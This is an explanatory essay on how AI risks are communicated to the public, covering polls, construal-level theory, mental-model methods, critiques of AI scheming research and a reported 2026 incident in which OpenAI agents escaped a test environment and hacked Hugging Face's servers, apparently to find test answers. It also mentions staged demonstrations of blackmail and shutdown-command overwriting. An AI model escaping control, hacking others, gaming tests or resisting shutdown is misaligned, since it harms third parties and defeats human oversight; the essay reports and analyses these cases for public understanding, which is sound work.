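# Explaining urgent, abstract AI risks to the general public

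## What is being explained, by whom and to whom

Risk communication is the study and practice of telling people about possible harms so that they can judge them and act. Doctors do it when they describe a drug's side effects, and public agencies do it before floods and epidemics. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies, campaigners, researchers and officials have been trying to explain the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), often harms that have not happened yet. They speak to a lay audience of people without specialist training in AI, including most voters, journalists and legislators.

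### The dangers in question

Most of the messages concern misuse, cyberattacks or loss of control. Misuse means a person uses AI to do harm on purpose, for instance to help make a biological weapon. A cyberattack is a break-in to computer systems, which AI can speed up or carry out alone. Loss of control means AI systems do things nobody intended and people cannot stop or correct them.

One event can fall under more than one of these names. In summer 2026, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped a test environment and hacked into another company's servers. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, wrote later that year that nobody had told the agents to do this. Neither company knew about it at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

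Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of a society or humanity, through misuse or loss of control. An existential risk is a catastrophic risk that could end humanity or permanently disempower it. Present-day harms are those people already report, such as fraud, biased decisions and danger to children.

Catastrophic AI risks are the hard ones to explain because most lie ahead and have few precedents, whereas someone warning of a flood can point to the last time the river rose. The escape of summer 2026 is a precedent for a small loss of control, but a listener still has to reason from it to a large one.

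The evidence is also technical. 80,000 Hours suggests telling elected representatives that the length of task AI can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months, and that OpenAI finds its latest model harder to monitor than any before. A lay listener needs help with both points. "Length" means the time a skilled person would need for the task, not the time the model runs. Monitoring a model means checking its reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, which matters only to someone who already suspects it might misbehave.

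### Who sends the messages, and in what form

Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI models, warn the public about a product that they also sell and want to be trusted with. By October 2026 their leaders were calling for a slowdown so that government regulation could catch up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Individual employees can be blunter than their employers. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the laboratory Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, the Straits Times reported.

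Advocacy groups want people to pressure governments. In its late-2026 message, 80,000 Hours asks readers to tell friends and colleagues about their worries, post about them, and write to, call and visit their representatives.

In principle, research bodies (universities, think tanks, testing institutes) want readers to accept a finding and give it the right weight. In practice, research and advocacy can be hard to separate. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, come from the Seismic Foundation, which works on public awareness of AI risk, the campaign agency Blue State, and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They open by asking whether to engage the public on AI risk and answer that the evidence supports doing so. The paper contains useful data, but its writers openly want a public movement.

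Governments want people to support a policy or follow official advice, which doesn't always require alarming them. President Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, and has resisted a slowdown for fear that China would gain an advantage. Governments are also an audience, and for a long time they were the most important one for people worried about catastrophic risk. Transformer's spring 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes years of closed-door meetings among researchers, executives and policymakers.

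There were two reasons for that habit. Ordinary people do not draft policy, and publicity might start the race that the warnings were meant to prevent. The second worry had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. But in Transformer's view, the habit also left the public argument to industry lobbyists and populist politicians. As a result, many of the people now addressing the public are fairly new to it.

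They use a handful of formats:

- A one-sentence statement puts many prominent signatures under very few words. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published the best-known one in 2023.
- An open letter adds a demand. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called for a pause in training the most powerful models.
- A scenario tells a possible future as a story with dates. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, came out in 2025.
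- An advertisement buys the attention of people who were not looking for the subject. AI billboards lined Highway 101 in San Francisco in spring 2026, though Transformer found them cryptic.
- In a sponsored video an organisation pays a presenter whom viewers already follow. Videos also travel without payment: in late 2026 80,000 Hours asked readers to pass on *AI just crossed the terrifying line — now what?*, from the channel Kurzgesagt.
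- A private briefing gives a few people with power what the public does not hear. Trump's White House meeting with technology leaders in September 2026 was an occasion for this kind of talk. Afterwards the president said publicly that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

### To inform, to persuade, to prompt action

A message about risk can aim to inform people, persuade them or prompt them to act. Persuading them might mean changing their minds about how bad or how likely a harm is, or about what the government should do. The action might be writing a letter, voting, donating or updating software. Success at one of these aims is weak evidence of success at another.

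In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults that ended on September 20, 2026, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for slower development and more oversight. This suggests that the calls reached most people, but not that most people could explain why a company would ask to be slowed down. In the same poll, 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing and 13% thought it would be a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or did not answer. We can't tell from one poll how much of that 55% was a result of the calls.

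Far fewer people take action. When a group called Stop the AI Race rallied outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, by Transformer's estimate. That was six months before the poll, and joining a street protest takes a lot of commitment. Still, Trippenbach and colleagues see the same pattern over a longer period. Concern about losing control of AI has held steady at about 60% in various polls, yet web searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 statement, the pause letter and the international summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Search counts are a rough measure, since people can worry without looking anything up, but they suggest that headlines about extinction led few people to learn more.

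A message can also prompt action that its senders abhor. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man police arrested had written about existential risk from AI and posted in the online forum of PauseAI, an activist group that unequivocally condemned the attack. Transformer suggests that such violence may have been foreseeable, given that a small technical community raised the alarm before building a broad coalition to give people something political to do. One case cannot establish that, but it is a reason to ask what kind of action a message prompts, as well as how much.

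When reading research on this subject, it helps to look first at what a study measured, because a quiz score, a rating of agreement, a stated willingness to sign a petition and an actual signature are different results. Trippenbach and colleagues report that existential risk came last in their message test, but they were ranking messages by their potential to mobilize people, and respondents may still have fully believed this one.

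### What Americans think in late 2026

Much of the American public already seems persuaded that AI carries serious risks. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the pace is about right and 8% said it is too slow, the Los Angeles Times reported. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said "too fast". Roughly eight in ten adults said it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

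The figure on pace looks solid. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of respondents held that view in a February survey, while 16% were not sure. The AP-NORC answers leave almost no room for unsure respondents, yet the share worried about speed is nearly the same in both surveys. They differ in the share content with the pace, which was only 19% in Pew's survey.

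The figures on human survival vary far more. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" It found 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which headlines combined as 73%. A month later ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos asked about the level of risk instead, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH.

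These two results are consistent. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably be very concerned without calling the risk high. But it would be a mistake to quote the 73% as the share of Americans who expect a disaster.

Max Roser, of the data publication Our World in Data, compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) because a question's wording can affect the answers. Roser used only polls that choose respondents at random and left out opt-in polls, which anyone can join online. To show how inaccurate opt-in polls can be, Roser cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew asked a random sample the same question and got 3%.

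In Roser's comparison, many people choose a middle answer when one is offered, but negative answers outnumber positive ones every time. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 (Pew Research Center, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). Among people over 30, most of the rise came in the first two years after 2021, while among younger adults it has continued.

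The public's fears only partly match the experts' warnings, though. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked respondents to choose, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm (misuse) and 33% more about autonomous agents (loss of control). In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI will hack secure systems and 65% a high risk that it will eliminate many jobs, both about twice the figure for extinction. While 57% called AI bad for society, the same respondents split almost evenly on whether it is good or bad for them personally, so many people evidently think of AI as a problem for others.

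### Concern without priority

Salience is how high people rank an issue among those that matter to them, not what they think about it. A voter can find AI alarming without ever basing a vote on it. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among others.

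A newer American measure comes from Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published a month before the congressional elections of November 2026. Of registered voters, 44% called AI very important to their vote, which put it eleventh of sixteen issues. Some of the others, in percent:

| Issue | Supporters of Democratic candidates | Supporters of Republican candidates | All registered voters |
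|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 88 | 82 | 84 |
| Future of democracy | 85 | 69 | 73 |
| Healthcare | 82 | 53 | 68 |
| Immigration | 53 | 72 | 59 |
| Artificial intelligence | 54 | 34 | 44 |
| Environment and climate | 66 | 15 | 41 |

The two surveys cannot show whether AI has overtaken climate change since 2025, because they covered different populations and Pew let voters call as many issues very important as they liked, which is an easier test than a ranking. The table does show a fairly modest party gap on AI, 20 points compared with 51 on climate.

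"AI" in a list of issues can also mean many things. For many voters in 2026 it probably meant data centers, the large buildings full of computers on which AI models run. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports exit polls in which over half of midterm voters called data centers a major factor and big majorities opposed having one built in their own community. Earlier CBS polling had traced the public's doubts about data centers to their effects on the environment and resources. More voters, about nine in ten, named the cost of living and government corruption as major factors in early figures from CBS News (2026), and the economy came first when voters had to pick a single issue. None of these polls measured how many people voted with loss of control over AI in mind.

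The gap between concern and priority matters because, Trippenbach and colleagues argue, elites and institutions settle issues that few voters care strongly about. In the United States, that favours an industry with money to spend. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political committees, had reported raising more than $75 million by spring 2026. 80,000 Hours also sees this gap, saying that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but do not yet consider it extremely important. The group expects future incidents to change that quickly, though this forecast may be wrong.

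If the diagnosis is right, another message that AI is dangerous will mostly repeat what Americans already believe. Legislators would respond to evidence that particular voters care enough about a specific danger to act. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people who fear extinction or bioweapons to say so directly when they contact a representative, so that the office does not file their message under general complaints about AI.

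## Why some risks feel abstract, and what makes them concrete

People who want voters to care about a specific AI danger usually try to make it feel closer by describing it as happening this decade, in this country, to people like the listener. This approach comes from a theory about psychological distance, which is useful for finding what a message leaves out. But the evidence that closeness changes how people think or act is weaker than the usual advice suggests.

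### Four kinds of distance

Psychological distance is how remote something feels from oneself, here and now. Something can feel remote because it is far off in time or place, happens to people unlike oneself, or seems unlikely. According to the best-known account, *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (Trope and Liberman, 2010), people think about remote things more abstractly than about near ones.

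*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) uses a friend's wedding to illustrate the idea that people think more abstractly about distant events. A year before the wedding, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and the couple's love for each other, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

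Now take the claim "advanced AI could escape human control". It is remote in all four ways:

- Time: it has no date. Writers of dated scenarios such as *AI 2027* try to fix this.
- Place: it happens in a data center or "on the internet", not in a town the listener knows.
- Social relation: the people involved are researchers and executives, and the victim is humanity, which means nobody in particular.
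- Likelihood: nothing on that scale has happened, and most listeners have only seen it in films.

A scam call that uses AI to copy a grandchild's voice is near on all four counts. A writer could also make the escape feel closer by naming a year, a city and a hospital. But each added detail makes the story less likely to come true as told, even as it becomes easier to picture, and a sceptical listener may reject the whole danger because of one implausible detail.

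Calderon and colleagues also found little support for the theory itself when they tested it on 11,775 people in 78 laboratories. Participants chose whether to describe everyday actions by how or why they are done. Locking a door, for instance, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". If the theory is right, people who imagine doing these things next year should pick more "why" descriptions than people who imagine doing them tomorrow. They did, but the average difference was only about a third of an item out of 19, or 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original 1998 experiment. Physical distance and likelihood made no reliable difference. Social distance had the opposite effect, but this disappeared once the team accounted for "why" descriptions often sounding nicer.

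Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that many participants were inattentive or not native speakers, and that some of the materials were confusing. They also reported a new experiment in which distance in time did have an effect. Inattention probably isn't the full explanation, since Calderon and colleagues got nearly the same result for time after excluding everyone who failed a comprehension check. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, reports further evidence against the theory, with 19 of 20 published studies failing to replicate in larger samples.

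The four kinds of distance are still a useful checklist, because each points to information that a message may lack. But a writer who wants people to think concretely should supply concrete details rather than rely on a nearer date or place.

### Whether closeness leads to action

Climate communicators have tried for years to make climate risks feel less distant, with mixed results. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* (Nobel and Hiscox, 2025) reports one of the better field experiments. In the weeks before Australia's 2023 summer wildfire season, a bank emailed 12,985 customers in fire-prone areas about protecting their homes. About half of the emails named the customer's suburb. Of the customers who received those emails, 0.96% clicked a link to learn more, compared with 0.48% of the others.

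Naming the suburb doubled the response, but that means 62 people clicked instead of 31. Those who clicked did not necessarily clear their gutters. Nobel and Hiscox also note that naming people's suburb may work through their attachment to the place as well as by making the risk feel closer.

Researchers disagree about how much it helps to make climate change feel less distant. According to one review, attempts to do so work only under some conditions. In a later review, researchers argue that climate change already feels less distant to people than communicators assume. But in a study that compared 11 messages and exercises among 59,440 people in 63 countries, the one that brought climate change closer did most to strengthen the belief that it threatens society. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a paper about hikers affected by wildfires, reports little evidence that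 reducing distance leads to climate action on its own, and notes that many of the supporting findings are only correlations.

If AI is like climate change in this respect, closeness would mainly strengthen many Americans' existing belief that the danger is real.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

A remote risk can also be frightening. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *Perception of Risk* (1987), described surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear reactors, on a long list of qualities. Many of the ratings went together, and Slovic reduced them to two main factors:

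- Dread is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, and when the people at risk are not the ones who benefit.
- Unfamiliarity is high when a hazard is new, invisible and poorly understood by science, and when its harm comes late.

Nuclear power scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings, by contrast, mostly followed expected deaths per year.

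Loss of control over AI has almost every quality on both lists, so Slovic's account predicts that people will find it alarming even though it is far away in all four senses. In polls, most Americans say they are concerned about human survival, which fits Slovic's account better than it fits an explanation based on distance.

A message can also be both abstract and frightening. A listener can dread AI without any idea of how a disaster would unfold. That person may support regulation in general but can't judge whether a particular rule would help.

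### Finding out what people need to know

When a risk feels abstract, experts usually explain more, and they tend to explain whatever they find important. M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman proposed a more disciplined approach in *Risk Communication: A Mental Models Approach* (2002). A mental model is a person's picture of how something works, which they use to decide what to do. Morgan and his colleagues recommend comparing the experts' mental model with the lay audience's, then writing about the differences that would change a decision.

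Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. It decays within days, and better ventilation can solve the problem. But in interviews, some people thought that radon contaminates a house permanently, so they saw little point in testing for it. A leaflet with more facts about lung cancer would not have corrected that mistake.

Suppose a group wanted to use the method on the common belief that people could simply switch off a dangerous AI. It would go like this:

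1. Experts map everything that affects the outcome. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong, work out which system is responsible, have the power to stop it and be willing to bear the cost. The shutdown has to reach every copy, and the AI must not prevent it.
2. Interviewers ask lay people open questions and let them answer in their own words. If someone says "they'd just pull the plug", the interviewer asks who would do it and how they would know that they should. A questionnaire for a larger sample then shows how common each belief is.
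3. The group looks for the gaps that matter. Somebody who doesn't know how a computer chip works can still judge a law on monitoring AI. Somebody who assumes that the company would notice trouble at once probably can't.
4. Writers address that gap in plain words. "You can only switch off an AI if you know what it is doing" might be enough.
5. Fresh readers explain the text back, and the writers revise it. If readers now say that an AI will fight anyone who reaches for the plug, the text has replaced one misleading picture with another.

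The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 is a reason to put noticing a problem first. The models seem to have been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI then deactivated its unreleased model. The off switch worked, but for days nobody knew they needed it. A good explanation would therefore say that the lay belief that people can just switch an AI off is half right.

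Radon is an easier subject than AI, though, because scientists agree on how it behaves. AI experts disagree about the last item on the map, whether an AI would try to prevent a shutdown. A group using the method would have to show readers that disagreement or pick a side.

### Analogies and films

An analogy makes an unfamiliar danger more concrete by comparing it to a familiar one. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that, before the summer of 2026, some AI security experts thought governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". Slovic had used the same accident, a partial meltdown at a Pennsylvania nuclear plant in 1979, to show how a small event can have large effects. Nobody died, but the accident badly hurt the nuclear industry because many people took it as a sign that the operators did not understand their own technology.

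The nuclear analogy is a reasonable prediction of how the public would react, but a poor description of AI. Unlike an AI model, a reactor stays in one place and cannot be copied. The United States also had a nuclear regulator by 1979, whereas most governments had set no binding safety rules for frontier AI laboratories when Kahn and Forlini wrote. Listeners who know about nuclear power but not AI cannot tell which parts of the analogy apply.

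Analogies can also make a danger look smaller. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Gary Marcus wrote that the models were not trying to take over the world, as in the *Terminator* films, but just trying to cheat on a test. The comparison is easy to understand and is a fair description of their apparent aim, but it understates what they did to achieve it, which was to break into another company's servers.

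Films come to people's minds whether or not a speaker mentions them. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced the break-in, one reader commented that it was "literally the plot of terminator 2". A film supplies a vivid picture at no cost, but the picture includes a machine that hates people, and often a robot body. Someone who is waiting for those will not recognise loss of control when it looks like a computer security report. The reference can also suggest that the speaker is making things up. Peter Wallich, an AI policy expert who formerly worked for the UK's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that people had long dismissed warnings about misaligned AI as science fiction. (A misaligned model chooses actions that its users don't intend or want.)

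For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. The interviewees thought that the dominant stories, in which AI either solves everything or threatens everyone, distract and mislead the public. They wanted more stories about what AI can do now and how people meet it in daily life. However, the interviews predate ChatGPT, and they recorded experts' impressions of the public without measuring how the public responds. Stories about everyday AI would also do little to explain dangers that people don't meet in daily life.

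### Staged demonstrations

Researchers can also show the danger on a small scale through a staged demonstration, in which they put an AI model in an invented situation and see whether it misbehaves. In one well-known example, a model playing an office assistant discovered an employee's affair and used it for blackmail. Such a result is concrete, easy to retell, and involves an existing AI.

The most detailed criticism is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. It compares studies of AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. An AI is scheming when it secretly and strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend.

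Those attempts also produced wonderful stories. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and his trainers. Terrace found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs, and that Nim's longest utterance, 16 signs begging for an orange, had little or no grammar. After these findings, funding for the field collapsed.

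Summerfield and colleagues make four complaints about research on scheming:

- Much of the evidence is anecdotal. A famous story has the model GPT-4 hiring a worker on the website TaskRabbit and deceiving them in order to pass a test for humans. In fact a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing.
- Many studies lack a proper comparison. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to certain questions, and it did. This may only show that models follow instructions.
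- Researchers have not agreed on what would count as scheming, so an alarming cover story can do much of the work.
- The language is often too strong. Words such as "pretending" imply beliefs and intentions that the experiments do not establish.

To test whether a model can be switched off, researchers give it a series of maths problems and, partway through, tell it to shut down. Sometimes the model overwrites the shutdown command. Summerfield and colleagues argue that a model with two conflicting instructions will sometimes follow one and sometimes the other, and that nobody would worry if the conflict were about which dessert to recommend.

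This is a good objection to tests in which the researchers also tell the model to finish its task at all costs. It works less well for runs in which models overwrote the command despite an explicit instruction not to, which Summerfield and colleagues also mention. They say they want better experiments because they take the possibility of scheming, and even of existential risk, seriously.

A member of the public can ask whether the researchers set the whole thing up, and often they partly did. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that anyone who tells such an anecdote also say how often the behaviour occurred and under what conditions. These details make the story duller but easier to defend against a hostile question.

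### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 escape began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The company had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full capabilities. After escaping their test environment, the models broke into Hugging Face's systems over the internet, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then used an AI model to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events.

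The public learned about this in pieces. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) first, when it knew that it was dealing with an AI agent system but not whose. OpenAI (2026) published its own account five days later and then added updates. It gave its fullest account in a late August report, which Metz and Stone describe in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

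| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI agent system had broken in. Nobody knew which model was behind it. |
| July 21 | OpenAI | OpenAI's own models had done it during a test, with reduced safeguards. |
| July 28 | OpenAI | The models had also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model. |
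| July 29 | OpenAI | Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, would assess the models' behaviour. |
| August 26 | OpenAI | Models under test had been reaching the internet since late May, and an internal team had noticed. |

The early announcements did not give the date of the attack. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that neither company had stated it exactly by July 24. The July 11 date comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that OpenAI took about ten days to confirm to Hugging Face that its models were responsible. Former OpenAI insiders publicly asked for more detail, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "radical transparency" on July 25, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

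### A warning, a failure or an advertisement

The incident did not explain itself, and people drew very different lessons from it.

Many safety researchers took the attack as a warning. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told Kahn and Forlini that it should be a "wake-up call to take loss of control seriously". Nobody intended or supervised the attack, and it did real harm. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, described it as the kind of "warning shot" that safety advocates had long worried about.

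Others saw a company that had failed to secure its laboratory. The cybersecurity researcher Jake Williams strongly suspected a "control failure" and asked why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again. The August report strengthened this view. Sabin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Metz and Stone report that OpenAI admitted some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

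A third group suspected that the announcement was meant as publicity. Kahn and Forlini point out that a company is also boasting about its model when it announces that the model hacked another firm unaided. Marcus quotes a software engineer's view that OpenAI's first account "reads like marketing", though Marcus still thought the hack should be a wake-up call. There are some grounds for the suspicion, since OpenAI mentions "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" in that account and invites security teams to apply for access to its models.

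But a publicity motive accounts for the wording much better than for the event. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in first and reported it to the police. OpenAI then had to admit that it had lost track of its own models, and later that it had seen signs of trouble weeks before. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the idea that the attack was a marketing pitch and calls the case a total lack of oversight.

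The other two readings are compatible. A company can be careless with a dangerous system, and carelessness is one way people could lose control of AI. OpenAI's view changed in this direction. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

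Only some of the complaints about staged demonstrations apply to this incident. Hugging Face was a real victim, and no researcher had suggested it as a target. But OpenAI had told the models to practise hacking and had removed safeguards that might have prevented the attack. So the case is good evidence that a developer can lose control of models under test without noticing. It is much weaker evidence of what a model with its normal safeguards would do, and almost no evidence of whether an AI would seek power for its own sake.

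People with other causes also used the incident. Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Within days, Perrigo reports, dozens of companies led by Nvidia had formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for defence. Safety advocates worried about downloadable models because users can sometimes remove their safeguards.

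A real incident has weaknesses of its own. The facts come out late and partly from the company at fault, and every side fits them to its own argument. Nobody can produce an incident on demand, and the next danger may look quite different from the last.

### An incident in a focus group

Engagious, an American message-testing firm, tested arguments about AI risk using dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen to show how they feel about each passage. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, one on July 28 and 29 and one on August 13 and 20. The participants were conservative and liberal men and women.

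In the first round, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident.

Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants now saw as real what they had considered conjecture in July, and future dangers no longer seemed like implausible scaremongering. Many were horrified. They brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*, perhaps prompted by a line in the new script acknowledging that the danger sounds like Hollywood. The film reference seems to have helped in this case, perhaps because it came with a real event.

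Most participants had not heard of the incident, even though the second round took place three to four weeks after OpenAI's admission, which had made news around the world. People who follow AI closely may assume everybody knows a story like this when most of the public has missed it.

Engagious recommends starting the message with present problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moving to the incident, then to future catastrophes, and ending with specific laws. One such law would require companies to have a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. The kill switch may appeal to people partly because they already believe that switching off an AI is simple. If so, the message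 would win support for the rule without correcting that belief.

Participants had already supported all six proposed policies in the first round, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. So the incident seems to have changed how plausible the danger felt, but nothing suggests it was needed to win support.

There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. They come from focus groups, not a random sample of the public. The topline doesn't give the number of participants or the size of any effect, so "sizable" is Engagious' own judgement. Dials record how people feel while they listen, so the results don't show what participants believed a month later. The scripts also differed in several ways. Besides swapping the executives for the incident and mentioning Hollywood, Engagious replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the much higher-scoring argument that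 it is dehumanizing.

Most of the script's persuasive effect may well have come from the incident. To find out, Engagious would have to randomly assign people to hear one of two scripts that differ only in the passage about the incident, and ask them again some weeks later.

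## Urgency, deadlines and false alarms

A speaker who has convinced someone that a danger is real usually goes on to call it urgent. That can mean at least three different things:

- The harm is near, like a wildfire that will reach the town tonight.
- The chance to prevent the harm is closing, whether or not the harm itself is near.
- Preparation takes a long time, so people have to start well before the harm arrives.

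Suppose a coastal city expects dangerous floods from about 2060. A sea wall would take twenty years to plan, pay for and build, and developers are about to cover the only strip of land where it could stand. The council needs to decide this year, even though the floods are decades away.

Some AI risks call for action long before any harm occurs. Once a company publishes a model that anyone can download, nobody can recall the copies, so the chance to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation ends at release, even if years pass before someone misuses it. Preparation can also be slow. A new regulator needs a law, a budget and technical staff, and large organisations need time to replace their encryption. US agencies and eight technology companies urged them in December 2026 to do so quickly, according to Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*. A legislator who expects superintelligence (AI far more capable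 than people at nearly everything) no sooner than 2045 could therefore still want to vote on a safety law now.

It matters which of these a speaker means, because a year without harm counts against a forecast of harm within the year, but not against the claim that the city needs a wall.

### The climate deadline

In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, reported that limiting global warming to 1.5°C would require the world to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. This was a statement about a shrinking chance to meet a target. Headlines shortened it to "12 years" to limit a catastrophe, and in January 2019 the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez described young people as feeling that the world would end in 12 years if nobody dealt with climate change.

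Some climate researchers objected. Myles Allen, who had helped write the IPCC report, asked protesters to stop saying that something globally bad would happen in 2030. He argued that harm was already happening and that every further half degree of warming would add to it, without a sudden jump at 1.5°C. Asayama and colleagues, in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), urged the IPCC to challenge the deadline openly.

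Admittedly, few people would have remembered the 45% figure. But the slogan "12 years" left out what the 2030 deadline was for, and many listeners assumed it meant the end of the world.

### How people respond to a warning

Disaster researchers have mostly studied harm that is hours or days away. Mileti and Sorensen (1990), in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, reviewed more than 200 studies for the US government. They describe a rough sequence in which people hear a warning, interpret it, decide whether to believe it, work out whether it applies to them, and choose what to do.

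Most people don't act on the first warning they hear. They phone relatives, ask neighbours what they plan to do and turn on the television. Researchers call this "milling". According to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), it happens whatever the hazard, the technology or the source of the warning. Many people also wait until their family is together.

Officials can shorten this delay but not eliminate it. The warnings that work best are specific, consistent and frequent, reach people through several channels, and come from a panel of experts and officials. They describe the hazard, the place, the time and what to do. Mileti and Sorensen would tell people about a wall of water 20 feet high moving at 40 miles per hour, because one person who hears "a dam may break" imagines a flood and another imagines shallow water. "Get to high ground" is also too vague,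 but people can act on "ground higher than the top of City Hall".

The public rarely panics, despite common worries, except when people face immediate death in a closed space without enough exits. People in danger also don't need a very short message. If a warning is short, they look elsewhere for the missing information and may be falsely reassured, for example by a neighbour who says the area never floods.

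Warnings about AI are hard for the public to confirm. People who hear a flood warning can look at the river and see other families loading their cars. But when they hear that AI may escape human control, they see nothing unusual around them, and a few minutes online turns up two professors who contradict each other. Repeating the warning won't fix this, but speakers could help by saying where experts disagree before listeners find out for themselves, and by pointing to evidence that a lay person can check, such as the Hugging Face incident.

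The National Academies cite researchers who want officials to sound certain during disasters even when some of the facts are ambiguous. That makes sense for a tornado ten minutes away. This piece of disaster advice works poorly for AI warnings because they go on for years, which gives listeners plenty of time to notice that a confident speaker was wrong.

### Underestimating growth

An AI warning can also sound premature because people tend to underestimate something that multiplies by the same factor in every period. This tendency is called exponential growth bias.

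Imagine that AI can now complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. After the first four months it has gained an hour. Someone who then adds an hour for every further four months will be close to the truth at first and badly wrong later:

| Months from now | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
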